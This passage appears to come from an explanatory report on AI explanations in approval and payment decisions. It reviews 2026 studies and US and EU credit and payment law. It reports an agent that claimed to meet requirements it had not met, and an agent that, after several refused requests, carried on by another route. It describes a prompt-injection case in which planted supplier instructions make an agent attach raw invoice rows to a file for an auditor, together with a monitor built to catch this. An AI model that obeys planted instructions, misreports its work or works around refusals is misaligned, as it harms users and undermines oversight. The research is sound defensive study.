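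### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Supporters of explanations can argue that these results reflect the kinds of explanation tested so far. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations reduce over-reliance when they reduce the effort of checking. Similarly, Fok and Weld's theory is that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets someone verify the answer. Consistent with this, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports from earlier research that people are more likely to defer to an AI system when its output is harder to check.

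*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence for this view. In the study, workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects, such as missing components. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless product and the AI's quality score for each image. Some workers also saw a heatmap marking where the AI had detected a possible defect.

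| Factory workers | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Time per image | 5.0 seconds | 4.9 seconds |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the scores on faultless and defective products, so a worker who approved everything would get only 50%. The heatmap helped workers follow good advice and reject bad advice, and it took no extra time. If the heatmap marks a component as missing, a worker can check that spot against the reference picture.

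The same researchers also gave 113 radiologists 50 chest X-rays to check for lung lesions. Heatmaps raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. With heatmaps, they followed 82.1% of correct predictions, up from 72.4%, but overruled only 50.8% of wrong ones, down from 57.7%. That fall matches the pattern in the invented example above, though Senoner and colleagues don't report whether it was statistically significant. A likely explanation is that looking at the marked area can show whether a component is missing, but often can't show whether a shadow is a lesion.

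Fraud review is more like the X-ray case, because an analyst who reviews Ana's payment can confirm that the payee is new and the hour unusual, but not that the invoice is genuine. A rationale that showed the old and new account numbers side by side would help the analyst see what to ask, but they would still need to phone the plumber. Amarasinghe and colleagues allowed ten minutes for this kind of investigation, so the most useful rationale might be one that helps analysts decide which orders to spend those ten minutes on.

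### A trial that could settle the question

A convincing trial would use many fraud analysts from several banks or retailers and randomly assign both the analysts and the cases to conditions. The analysts would review past payments whose outcomes are known, with fraud at its usual rate, and could escalate them as they normally do. The organisers would add a few past frauds that the model had approved automatically, because testing only uncertain cases can't show whether analysts would notice the model's confident mistakes.

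Every analyst would see the same score for a given payment. The first group would see only the score. The second would also get a fluent rationale from a current language model. The third would instead get a rationale that puts each claim beside the record needed to check it, such as the two account numbers. The fourth would get a text of similar length with no useful content, to test whether merely having something to read changes decisions. Half of each group would receive feedback on their mistakes, because Berger and colleagues' findings suggest that explanations may work only with feedback.

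The main result should be the share of frauds that analysts approve, along with the share of honest payments they refuse and the time they take. To detect a change in the share of frauds caught from $p_1$ to $p_2$, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, each group needs about

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

frauds. For an improvement from 50% to 55%, that is about 1,560, or 10,400 payments if 15% are fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues had about 75 frauds per condition. The number would have to be larger still because one analyst's decisions tend to resemble each other, and because comparing feedback with no feedback splits each group in two.

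At 51 seconds each, 10,400 payments take about 150 hours to review, so four groups would need about 600 hours before allowing for those complications. A large bank could manage that. If the rationale with records beat both the fluent one and the empty text, the bank would have good reason to pay for it. If all three produced the same results as the score alone, the bank could leave rationales off its analysts' screens and let them use the time saved to phone more customers.

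## Do explanations help ordinary users catch wrong approvals?

Unlike a fraud analyst, who reviews orders all day and can pass a suspicious one to a senior colleague, Ana gets a request on her phone while she is busy with something else. If she approves a forged invoice, she may have to bear the loss. Two experiments published in 2026 tested whether a clearer request helps people in her position. Clearer requests led to fewer wrong approvals in both, but neither experiment tested what happens when the explanation is wrong.

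### A sentence and a colour

People who own cryptocurrency use a wallet, a program that holds the secret keys to their assets. When they log in to a trading site or move money, the site sends the wallet a request, which they approve by signing. The request often appears as a string of code or a list of technical fields. One of the most dangerous kinds is a request for unlimited spending permission, which lets an app later take any amount of a particular currency from the wallet.

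Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, began by showing 30 people simulated requests on an ordinary wallet screen. The participants rated an unlimited permission as much riskier than a limited one (4.33 against 2.93 out of 5), but were almost as willing to sign it (40% against 43%).

Qin and Duan then built a decoder that translates a request before the wallet displays it. It checks that the request is well formed, splits it into fields and identifies what each one specifies, such as the app that would be allowed to spend, the currency and the limit. It then compares the result with known patterns of risky requests, such as an unlimited allowance. It fills in a sentence template, such as "You are granting Uniswap permission to spend up to 100 USDC on your behalf", and adds a green, yellow or red label. (Uniswap is a trading service, and USDC is a digital currency tied to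 the dollar.) The sentence comes from the data the person is about to sign, so a dishonest app can't simply supply a reassuring one.

In the main experiment, experienced wallet users decided whether to sign six simulated requests. One group saw an ordinary wallet screen, and the other also saw the decoder's sentence and colour.

| Request | Risk class | Signed with the ordinary screen | Signed with the sentence and colour |
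|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote in an online organisation | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Move tokens to another network | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Give unlimited spending permission | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

Qin and Duan report that overall accuracy rose from 67.9% to 84.2%. People using the decoder also signed low-risk requests more often, so it didn't just make them more suspicious.

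Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. Qin and Duan report 128 participants, 64 in each group, but no whole number of people out of 64 makes 36.5%. The percentages fit groups of 52 and 51, and one statistical test gives a total of 103, so 25 people seem to be missing from these results without explanation. The published accuracy figures don't match the table either. The table implies 62.5% and 87.8% on the four requests with a clear right answer, and counting either answer as right on the two medium-risk requests doesn't produce the published figures.

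The result for unlimited permission still looks solid, since 19 of 52 people signed it with the ordinary screen and 5 of 51 with the decoder. The phishing result is weaker. The difference between 17 of 52 with the ordinary screen and 9 of 51 with the decoder narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

### Did people read the sentence?

The experiment can't show which part of the decoder helped, because everyone in the second group saw the sentence and the colour together. Participants' comments suggest the colour mattered more. Qin and Duan report that 48 people commented on the risk labels and colours, but only 12 on the plain-language summaries. One person called the coloured warnings "the first thing I look at".

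The scoring also favoured the colour, because it showed the same expert-assigned risk classes that Qin and Duan used to mark the answers. Someone who never read the sentence could have got all four clear requests right by signing on green and refusing on red.

The yellow label seems to have put people off without telling them what was wrong. The share who agreed to move tokens to another network fell by 22 percentage points, even though participants were supposed to have started that transfer themselves. Nine people asked in their comments for more detail about the ratings, and one said, "If it says medium, I want to know why".

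Most importantly, Qin and Duan report no condition in which the sentence or the colour was wrong. The results therefore show that people follow correct warnings, which is useful, but not that they can catch mistakes. A new kind of fraud might match none of the decoder's known patterns and get a green label. One participant recognised the risk of errors, saying, "If it ever got something wrong, that would be worse than no explanation".

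### When a permitted step completes a forbidden result

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested approval screens for requests that look harmless on their own. The screens gave no verdict, so participants couldn't just follow a colour.

In the main example, a user asks an AI agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a supplier's note containing planted instructions, which lead it to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor.

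The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. An accurate display of this one action would show nothing wrong, yet approving it would send what the user wanted to keep back. To notice the problem, someone has to connect the original instruction, the copying and the attachment.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to make that connection. It records what the agent does, without relying on the agent's own description, and keeps a list of the sources behind every file. If the agent makes a new file $z'$ from the inputs $z_1,\dots,z_k$, the new list has to include everything on the old ones:

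$$L(z')\supseteq L(z_1)\cup\dots\cup L(z_k)$$

The file report.csv stays linked to the invoice rows whatever the agent calls it. A proper summary would also come from those rows, so the monitor needs information about how the agent made the file as well as which data it used.

The experiment had 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on forbidden requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

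| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions right | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
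| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen quoted the user's restriction and put a statement of the combined effect just above the buttons. In the auditor example, the statement was that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. People still had to decide whether that broke the restriction, and they could open the steps behind the statement to check it.

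Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The first three screens account for 22.5 of the 30.8 points by which wrong approvals fell. The value of rearranging the facts is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the last screen reduced wrong approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The evidence that the last screen saved people a few seconds is slightly better.

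People approved violations that depended on a chain of several steps equally often with the log and with the consequence statement (7 of 30 in each case). Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed for such violations and that a diagram of the chain might work better.

### The cost of refusing good requests

Users approved 110 of 120 legitimate requests with the shortest screen and 103 of 120 with the last one. The difference could be due to chance, but even a small drop matters a great deal when almost every request is legitimate.

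Let $r$ be the share of requests that are forbidden, $L$ the loss from approving one, and $C$ the cost of refusing a good one. If the rates in the table hold, replacing the shortest screen with the last one pays off when

$$r\,(0.550-0.242)\,L>(1-r)\,(0.917-0.858)\,C$$

If one request in 1,000 is forbidden, the new screen is justified only if a wrong approval does at least about 190 times as much harm as a needless refusal. For a forged €480 invoice, refusing an honest plumber would have to cost Ana less than about €2.50 in delay and annoyance. This calculation leaves out the extra reading time and assumes that people would be as alert to one bad request in 1,000 as they were when half the requests were bad.

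The monitor did better when it blocked actions directly, without a person having to read anything. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, this cut the number of runs in which an agent carried out a forbidden action from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one AI model and from 58 to 7 for another. Each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software handle clear cases and sending people the ones in which the monitor lacks evidence, with a clear statement of what is missing.

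But in a separate test, the monitor missed 7 of 120 violations and gave no conclusive result for 6 more. The volunteers saw only correct consequence statements, and Hossain and colleagues call for a study in which some are wrong or incomplete.

### When the explanation is wrong

A small experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, comes close to that test. Twelve employees of a large technology firm checked answers that an AI agent had found on the web, half of them wrong. They saw the usual record of the agent's steps for every answer, and for some they also saw a checklist of the task's requirements, with a green tick beside each one the agent had supposedly met. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement still got a tick if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it.

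| | Usual record | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Judging by the published averages, people missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy rose slightly with the checklist, but only because people no longer rejected correct answers. The checklist helped them find errors faster, but they found no more of them and felt surer about the ones they missed. The rise in confidence is only a rough estimate because it is based on 11 missed errors with each display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the conspicuous ticks may have contributed to it.

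Fluent text can have a similar effect. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked 205 people how far they trusted an AI system's answers to questions in subjects such as medicine, business and law. The right answers came with ordinary explanations and the wrong ones with persuasive explanations. About 65% of the time, people said they based their trust mainly on the explanation. In those cases, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, with average ratings of 4.53 and 4.59 out of 7.

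Prior knowledge helped people tell wrong answers from right ones. When people said they had relied on what they already knew, their trust ratings were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. They also trusted wrong answers to easy questions about a point less than wrong answers to hard ones. These are ratings of trust, not decisions with real stakes, and the people who relied on their own knowledge may have differed in other ways. But the pattern fits Ana's situation, because she knows which plumber came and roughly what the work should cost. A rationale that prompts her to use that knowledge would protect her better than one that depends on her following an argument about fraud patterns.

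An explanation can be wrong even when the evidence it cites is real. *Grounded but Misleading* (An, Ng and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of messages that a scam detector had correctly flagged. Some cited the detector's evidence, such as an urgent request to update bank details, and gave reasons why it was suspicious. Others cited the same evidence but described it as routine. Twenty-eight people rated the explanations on a scale of 1 to 5.

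| Explanations citing the detector's evidence | Accurate reading | Misleading reading |
|---|---|---|
| How helpful the explanation was | 4.27 | 3.00 |
| How well it drew on the message | 3.89 | 3.66 |

People partly noticed the misleading explanations, finding them much less helpful than the accurate ones. But they found them almost as well supported, and that small difference could be due to chance. An and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone would have answered the scam.

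This is a problem for Ana's first check, whether the stated facts are true. Suppose a rationale reads "The account number is new because the plumber has changed banks". She can confirm that the number is new, and that may make her more willing to believe that the plumber has changed banks, which she hasn't checked.

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, tested an AI assistant on a social media page with 270 Reddit users. A short panel explaining why the assistant had produced its output didn't reliably make it seem more intelligent or trustworthy. The risk that an explanation will lead people to trust an AI system when they shouldn't seems to depend on what the explanation contains and how convincing it is.

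People can also check carefully and still miss the problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that 36 people overseeing AI agents ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although how often they found the defects varied a lot. Ana could make the same mistake if she carefully compared the amount and date with the invoice but approved the payment without phoning the plumber.

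### What happens after the hundredth request

Most of these experiments lasted a single session. Over months of use, people may become habituated, responding less and less to a signal they have seen many times. Approval requests encourage this because, if one request in 500 is wrong, someone who approves everything without reading is right 99.8% of the time and rarely gets any sign that they should have looked.

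Even before habituation sets in, people don't spend long on a request. In Yan's simulated day, the group who decided every action took about eight seconds over each. The requests were in plain language and named the amount, but 12 of the 34 people approved $12 of travel insurance that nobody had asked for, and 11 approved a $25 lounge pass. The group whose software handled the routine actions saw fewer requests but blocked no more of the overreaching actions.

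The best evidence on longer use comes from software development, where people review changes written by AI agents before accepting them. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth of each reviewer's decisions. The rise was tied more closely to the reviewers' own experience than to the date, and the changes hadn't become noticeably smaller. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

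A rising approval rate doesn't prove that more errors got through. Reviewers may have learned how to give the agents better instructions, or which kinds of change the agents usually get right. To tell habituation from learning, researchers would need to know how many approved changes were faulty.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with people's files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both problems. People who face hundreds of approval requests in a session have an obvious reason to switch them off.

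The usual design of approval requests doesn't help users catch wrong approvals. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most requests in real products show a raw command on a single line. Others show only the question "Allow this action?", which leaves people more or less guessing.

### What people want from a request

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle agents' requests, then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues note that the true figure may be higher, and cite a report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its requests.

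People check some kinds of request more carefully than others. About 77% look more carefully when an agent asks to change or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Two-thirds are less likely to approve something that doesn't fit the task. These habits are sensible, but the last two would not catch the request in the auditor example, which was expected and fitted the task.

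When Salerno and colleagues asked what people would like to see, the most popular answers were about the agent's actions and limits.

| What people wanted | Share |
|---|---|
| A lasting record of what the agent did | 57.9% |
| Finer control over what it may do or use | 56.1% |
| More openness about its activity | 47.7% |
| A clearer view of what it had accessed | 45.8% |

A longer account of the agent's reasoning would probably not meet these wishes, since 42% already read less of it or skip it because they are short of time, tired or given too much information. Salerno and colleagues recommend making the important parts easier to find. They also recommend that requests show whether an action can be undone, because people are more cautious when it can't. For example, Ana could see in the request that she can cancel the payment until midnight, or that nobody can recall it once it has gone.

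Salerno and colleagues raise a further problem with refusals. One interviewee turned down several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. If Ana declines a transfer to the new account, she may mean "don't use this account" or "don't pay this invoice at all", and her assistant needs a way to distinguish the two. Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that learns from repeated approvals, since people may approve requests only because they are tired or in a hurry.

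The participants all worked with software, and most used agents for programming. None were approving payments from their own accounts. Someone who pays household bills may want something simpler.

### A trial with real money

To find out whether explanations protect people like Ana, a bank or wallet company would have to test the explanations on customers' own accounts over several months. Real fraud is too rare to provide the data. Confirming the difference between Hossain and colleagues' last two screens (32.5% against 24.2%) would take about 455 forged requests per group, by the same calculation as for the trial with analysts. At the 0.08% fraud rate mentioned earlier, each group would have to make about 570,000 payments to receive that many.

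The organisers would therefore have to send forged requests themselves and stop the money before it left the account. Customers would need to agree to this in advance, which would make them a little more alert than usual. With three forged requests per customer, each group would need a minimum of about 150 customers, and in practice more, as in the trial with analysts.

All the groups would see the payee, the amount and their original instruction. The first group would see nothing else, the second would also see a plain sentence about the consequence, the third a risk colour, and the fourth both. Comparing the groups would show whether the wallet users needed the sentence. Some of the forged requests would carry a mistaken explanation, such as a green label, because a customer's only protection in that case is to notice the mistake.

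The main measure would be the share of forged requests that people approve, calculated separately for correct and mistaken explanations. The organisers would also need to record how many genuine payments people refuse or delay, how long they take, and how often they check something outside the screen, for example by phoning the payee. Comparing the first weeks with the last would show whether any benefit wears off. Asking people how sure they were would show whether the explanation had given them false confidence.

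Two of these results would determine whether a label helps overall. Let $B$ be the fall in wrong approvals when the label is right, and $H$ the rise when it is wrong, both compared with no label. If the label is wrong on a share $e$ of forged requests, its net benefit is

$$(1-e)\,B-e\,H$$

Suppose people approve 35% of forgeries that have no label, 10% of those with a correct red label and 75% of those with a mistaken green one. Then $B$ is 25 points and $H$ is 40, so the label helps if it is wrong on fewer than 38% of forgeries. This error rate, $e$, depends on which forgeries reach customers. Forgers who could find out in advance which invoices get a green label would send only those.

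## Can a person use the stated reason to contest the decision?

Customers who are refused usually want the decision changed. If a lender turned them down over a debt they repaid years ago, they need to know that the debt counted against them before they can send proof of repayment. They don't need to know how many points they lost for it, or much else about the lender's model. American and European credit laws are both based on the view that people are owed reasons so that they can correct mistakes and challenge decisions, but people whose payments are declined have much weaker rights.

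### Refused credit in the United States

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The rule, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, doesn't allow a lender to say only that the applicant failed its "internal standards" or didn't reach a qualifying score.

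*Comment for 1002.9* is part of the official commentary on the regulation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for it. Under the commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. It must disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. If the lender automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, it must give the bankruptcy as the reason. If an application passes the scoring model but a loan officer then rejects it, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

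These rules amount to a legal duty to give faithful reasons, which is Ana's third check. Applicants still can't tell whether a lender has complied, and they may not learn much from a notice that does. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Applicants can easily guess what that means, but "number of accounts" could mean too many or too few. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help applicants. And because it lets lenders choose between comparison groups, two lawful notices about the same refusal could give different main reasons.

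The CFPB (2022) announced that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. The CFPB (2023) then said that lenders using AI may not pick reasons from the checklist on its sample forms if none of them accurately describes the real reason.

Neither document is still in force as guidance. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among the dozens of documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025, and both were still listed in June 2026. The agency said it might reissue some of the withdrawn items, according to WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*.

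The withdrawal didn't change the act or Regulation B, and the commentary's requirement to disclose the "actual reasons" has no exception for complicated models. A lender that can't identify the principal reasons for its model's decision still can't send a lawful notice. But lenders no longer have the agency's explicit warning about this, and an applicant who complains can't cite it as current guidance.

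### Refused credit in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires them, or a law with suitable safeguards permits them. When the basis is consent or a contract, the person can contest the decision, give their side and ask for a human to step in. They can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

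A German case tested who has to provide that information. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a company that supplies credit scores. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said its customers made the decisions. The German court saw a gap in the law because SCHUFA didn't have to explain a decision made by the lender, which couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

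The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a determining role in whether somebody gets credit (CJEU, 2023). A German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked for the reason, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

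The Vienna court handling the case appointed an expert, who thought CK needed her own data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that are assigned the same value. The expert would also have given her a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information.

The CJEU instead held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. But the Vienna court could decide that telling her how far different data would have changed the result, a counterfactual explanation, would be enough. If that court confirms that the result Dun & Bradstreet sent her differed from the profile behind the refusal,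 the company must also explain why.

The CJEU reasoned that people can't make full use of their right to contest a refusal if they can't understand why they were refused.

The ruling bears on all three of Ana's checks. A separate right of access lets people see the personal data a company holds on them, including any profile it has created, so they can check the facts. The explanation should help them see how those facts led to the result. The words "actually applied" make it unlawful to give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. But CK doesn't automatically get the list of other people's scores that the expert thought CK needed to verify the explanation.

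Trade secrets often hinder that kind of verification. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

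This is a step towards the arrangement that Bordt and colleagues' argument supports, in which an examiner with access to the model does the checking. But a judge who receives a formula in confidence may not be able to test it.

Both challenges also lasted more than five years. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. CK's dispute was over 10 euros a month, and few people would pursue that for as long as she did. She won her order in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it in February 2025. Even then, the case had to go back to Vienna because, as the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains, the Court interprets EU law but doesn't decide the dispute itself.

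### Article 86 of the AI Act

The current text of *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. They can ask an organisation that used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

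This right applies to decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, so it seems to cover a loan officer who consults an AI system but makes the decision themselves. The GDPR's rules on decisions made by software alone may not cover that case. But the right applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right, and AlgoSoc argues that its practical effect may be limited because the GDPR right overshadows it.

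Article 86 formally applies now, because the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets 2 August 2026 as the general start date and makes no exception for that article. But under an amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, a lender could argue that its system isn't yet high-risk and so Article 86 doesn't cover it. Systems already in use by that date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a credit model launched in 2026 could stay outside the rules for years.

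None of this is likely to help Ana with her invoice. The act's list of high-risk systems includes those that assess creditworthiness but makes an exception for those that detect financial fraud.

### When a payment is declined

Under Article 79 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank that refuses a payment order must notify the customer and, if possible, give the reasons and the procedure for correcting any factual mistakes that led to the refusal. The bank must withhold this information where another law forbids disclosure, as money-laundering rules can. Under Article 68, a bank that blocks a card, for example because it suspects fraud, must give its reasons unless doing so would compromise security or break another law.

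These exceptions let a bank be vague about why it refused a payment for suspected fraud, because a precise reason could nearly always help a fraudster. But the procedure for correcting mistakes is still useful to Ana, and a bank can describe it without revealing anything about its model.

A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of the directive. Negotiators had agreed the final text by spring 2026, but Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* lists formal votes and publication as still to come. National governments then have 21 months to adopt the new accompanying directive. The Paypers expects the new fraud rules to apply from late 2028, so the old rule still governs refusals.

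Ana might also rely on the GDPR, but neither CJEU judgment settles whether one declined payment affects a person significantly enough for the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to apply. CK's case shows that the sum doesn't have to be large, but losing a phone contract has a longer effect than having to pay a plumber the next morning. Either way, Ana can ask for the personal data behind the refusal. The CJEU's reasoning about credit profiles suggests that this could include her fraud score, though the bank might object that disclosing it would weaken its defences against fraud. The bank normally has a month to reply, which is too late to help someone whose payment has just been declined at a till.

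In the United States, a shopper whose credit card is declined usually has no right to a notice of reasons under Regulation B. An "adverse action" triggers the notice, but the definition of that term excludes an ordinary refusal to authorise a purchase at the point of sale. The exclusion doesn't apply if the bank is in effect closing the account or changing its terms for that customer. If an action fits both the definition and the exclusion, the exclusion prevails, according to BankersOnline's *Part 1002*. A debit card purchase isn't a request for credit, so Regulation B's duty to give reasons doesn't cover it either.

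The shopper's best practical option is to call the number on the card and ask whether the bank declined the payment. If it did, they can ask whether it has blocked the card or only this payment, and what they need to confirm for the payment to go through. If a tool that screens payments for the shop, such as Stripe's Radar, blocked it instead, the bank may have no reason to give. The SCHUFA case involved a similar gap, but the shopper has no equivalent ruling to rely on.

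### "Unusual activity" and "new payee, requested at 02:10"

Suppose Ana's bank could send her a notice about the declined invoice that reads either "unusual activity" or "new payee, requested at 02:10".

The Conversation's *Your bank's AI just blocked your payment* (2026) lists some of the information a fraud model may use, including the amount compared with recent spending, the type of merchant, the location, the time of day and the device. "Unusual activity" could refer to any of these, so Ana can reply that she requested the payment, but she has no particular fact to dispute.

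| | "Unusual activity" | "New payee, requested at 02:10" |
|---|---|---|
| Can she test a stated fact? | No | Yes, both the payee and the time |
| What mistake could she correct? | Only a belief that she didn't make the request | A payee wrongly marked as new, or a wrong time |
| Can she tell what would have changed the decision? | No | Not reliably |
| Can she tell whether this was the real reason? | No | No |

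The second notice could help Ana contest the decision if one of the facts in it is wrong. Suppose the assistant runs on a server in Tokyo and sent the local time there with its request. In winter, 02:10 in Tokyo is 18:10 the previous evening for Ana. She would see at once that the time was wrong, and with the right time, the scoring model from the earlier examples would accept the payment. A notice that gave only "unusual activity" as the reason would not show her the error.

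If both facts are right, the notice is less useful. Like a list of reason codes, it doesn't show that the payee and the hour were a problem only together. She could still offer evidence that the bank lacks. For example, she could tell the bank that she phoned the plumber on his old number and he confirmed the account. That would answer a concern about a new payee, but not one about an unfamiliar device.

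A better notice would also tell Ana what to do after checking the details: "If either detail is wrong, or you have confirmed the account number with the payee by phone, tell us here."

Even a specific and truthful notice can't support every kind of challenge. If the model treats people with foreign names more harshly, each of them may still get an accurate notice citing a new payee. Detecting the unequal treatment would take comparisons across many customers, as in the experiments with paired loan applications, and an authority or a court is much better placed than a customer to order them.

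### When the agent makes a payment it shouldn't have

If the approver lets the forged invoice through, Ana will want her money back, and the dispute will be about whether she authorised the payment. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a summary of US law by the law firm Goodwin, distinguishes disputes with the bank from disputes with the company that provides the agent. It describes the law on disputes with the bank as largely settled, mostly in the bank's favour.

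| Type of payment | When US law treats the agent's payment as authorised | Main way out for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic transfer from a consumer's account | The customer gave the agent their credentials, even if it then exceeded its instructions | Having told the bank beforehand that the agent no longer had permission |
| Consumer credit card | The agent had actual, implied or apparent authority | Disputing goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed |
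| Wire transfer or commercial payment order | Generally, the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith | Showing that the bank didn't follow the procedure |

If Ana lived in the United States and her assistant paid the forger from her bank account, the first row would probably apply. On Goodwin's reading, it wouldn't matter to the bank that she had meant a different account number. A record of her instructions would help her little, because the law presumes that she authorised the transfer even if the assistant exceeded those instructions. A credit card gives her more protection if a purchase goes wrong, but Goodwin notes that the merchant, not the bank, usually bears the loss.

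The record matters much more in a dispute with the assistant's provider. No statute directly covers such disputes, so courts would apply general legal principles case by case. According to Goodwin, the outcome depends on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

If Ana had told the assistant to pay up to 500 euros to the account on last year's invoice, the record would show that it broke her instructions. If she only said "pay the plumber's invoice", the provider could argue that the assistant did what she asked, and she could answer that she obviously meant a genuine invoice. In a similar example from Goodwin, an agent books a connecting flight that meets all of the user's conditions but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an unspoken condition. But if Ana had looked at the new account number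 and confirmed it, the record would help the provider.

Ana could also use the approver's rationale as evidence. If the logged reason is "approved because the account matches last year's invoice", she can produce that invoice and show that the statement is false. She wouldn't have to prove that this reason actually led the approver to accept the payment, which even researchers find difficult. A vague rationale such as "low risk" would give her nothing to disprove.

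But the provider normally keeps the log. Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that reflect it and keep the details of each transaction. Goodwin warns that a voice prompt or a ticked box isn't enough. Because Goodwin is advising companies on how to defend themselves, the records it recommends may well show what the user agreed to better than they show where the agent went wrong. The signed mandates described earlier would be fairer to Ana if she kept her own copy.

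### Measuring whether reasons lead to corrections

OQ's and CK's cases are evidence that companies can withhold reasons or give contradictory ones. They don't show how often this happens, because people whose cases reach the CJEU are not typical customers. To learn whether giving reasons leads to corrections, a bank or lender would need to know what happens to everyone it wrongly refuses.

The success rate of appeals, which is the easiest figure to publish, can be misleading. The share of mistakes that get corrected depends on two things:

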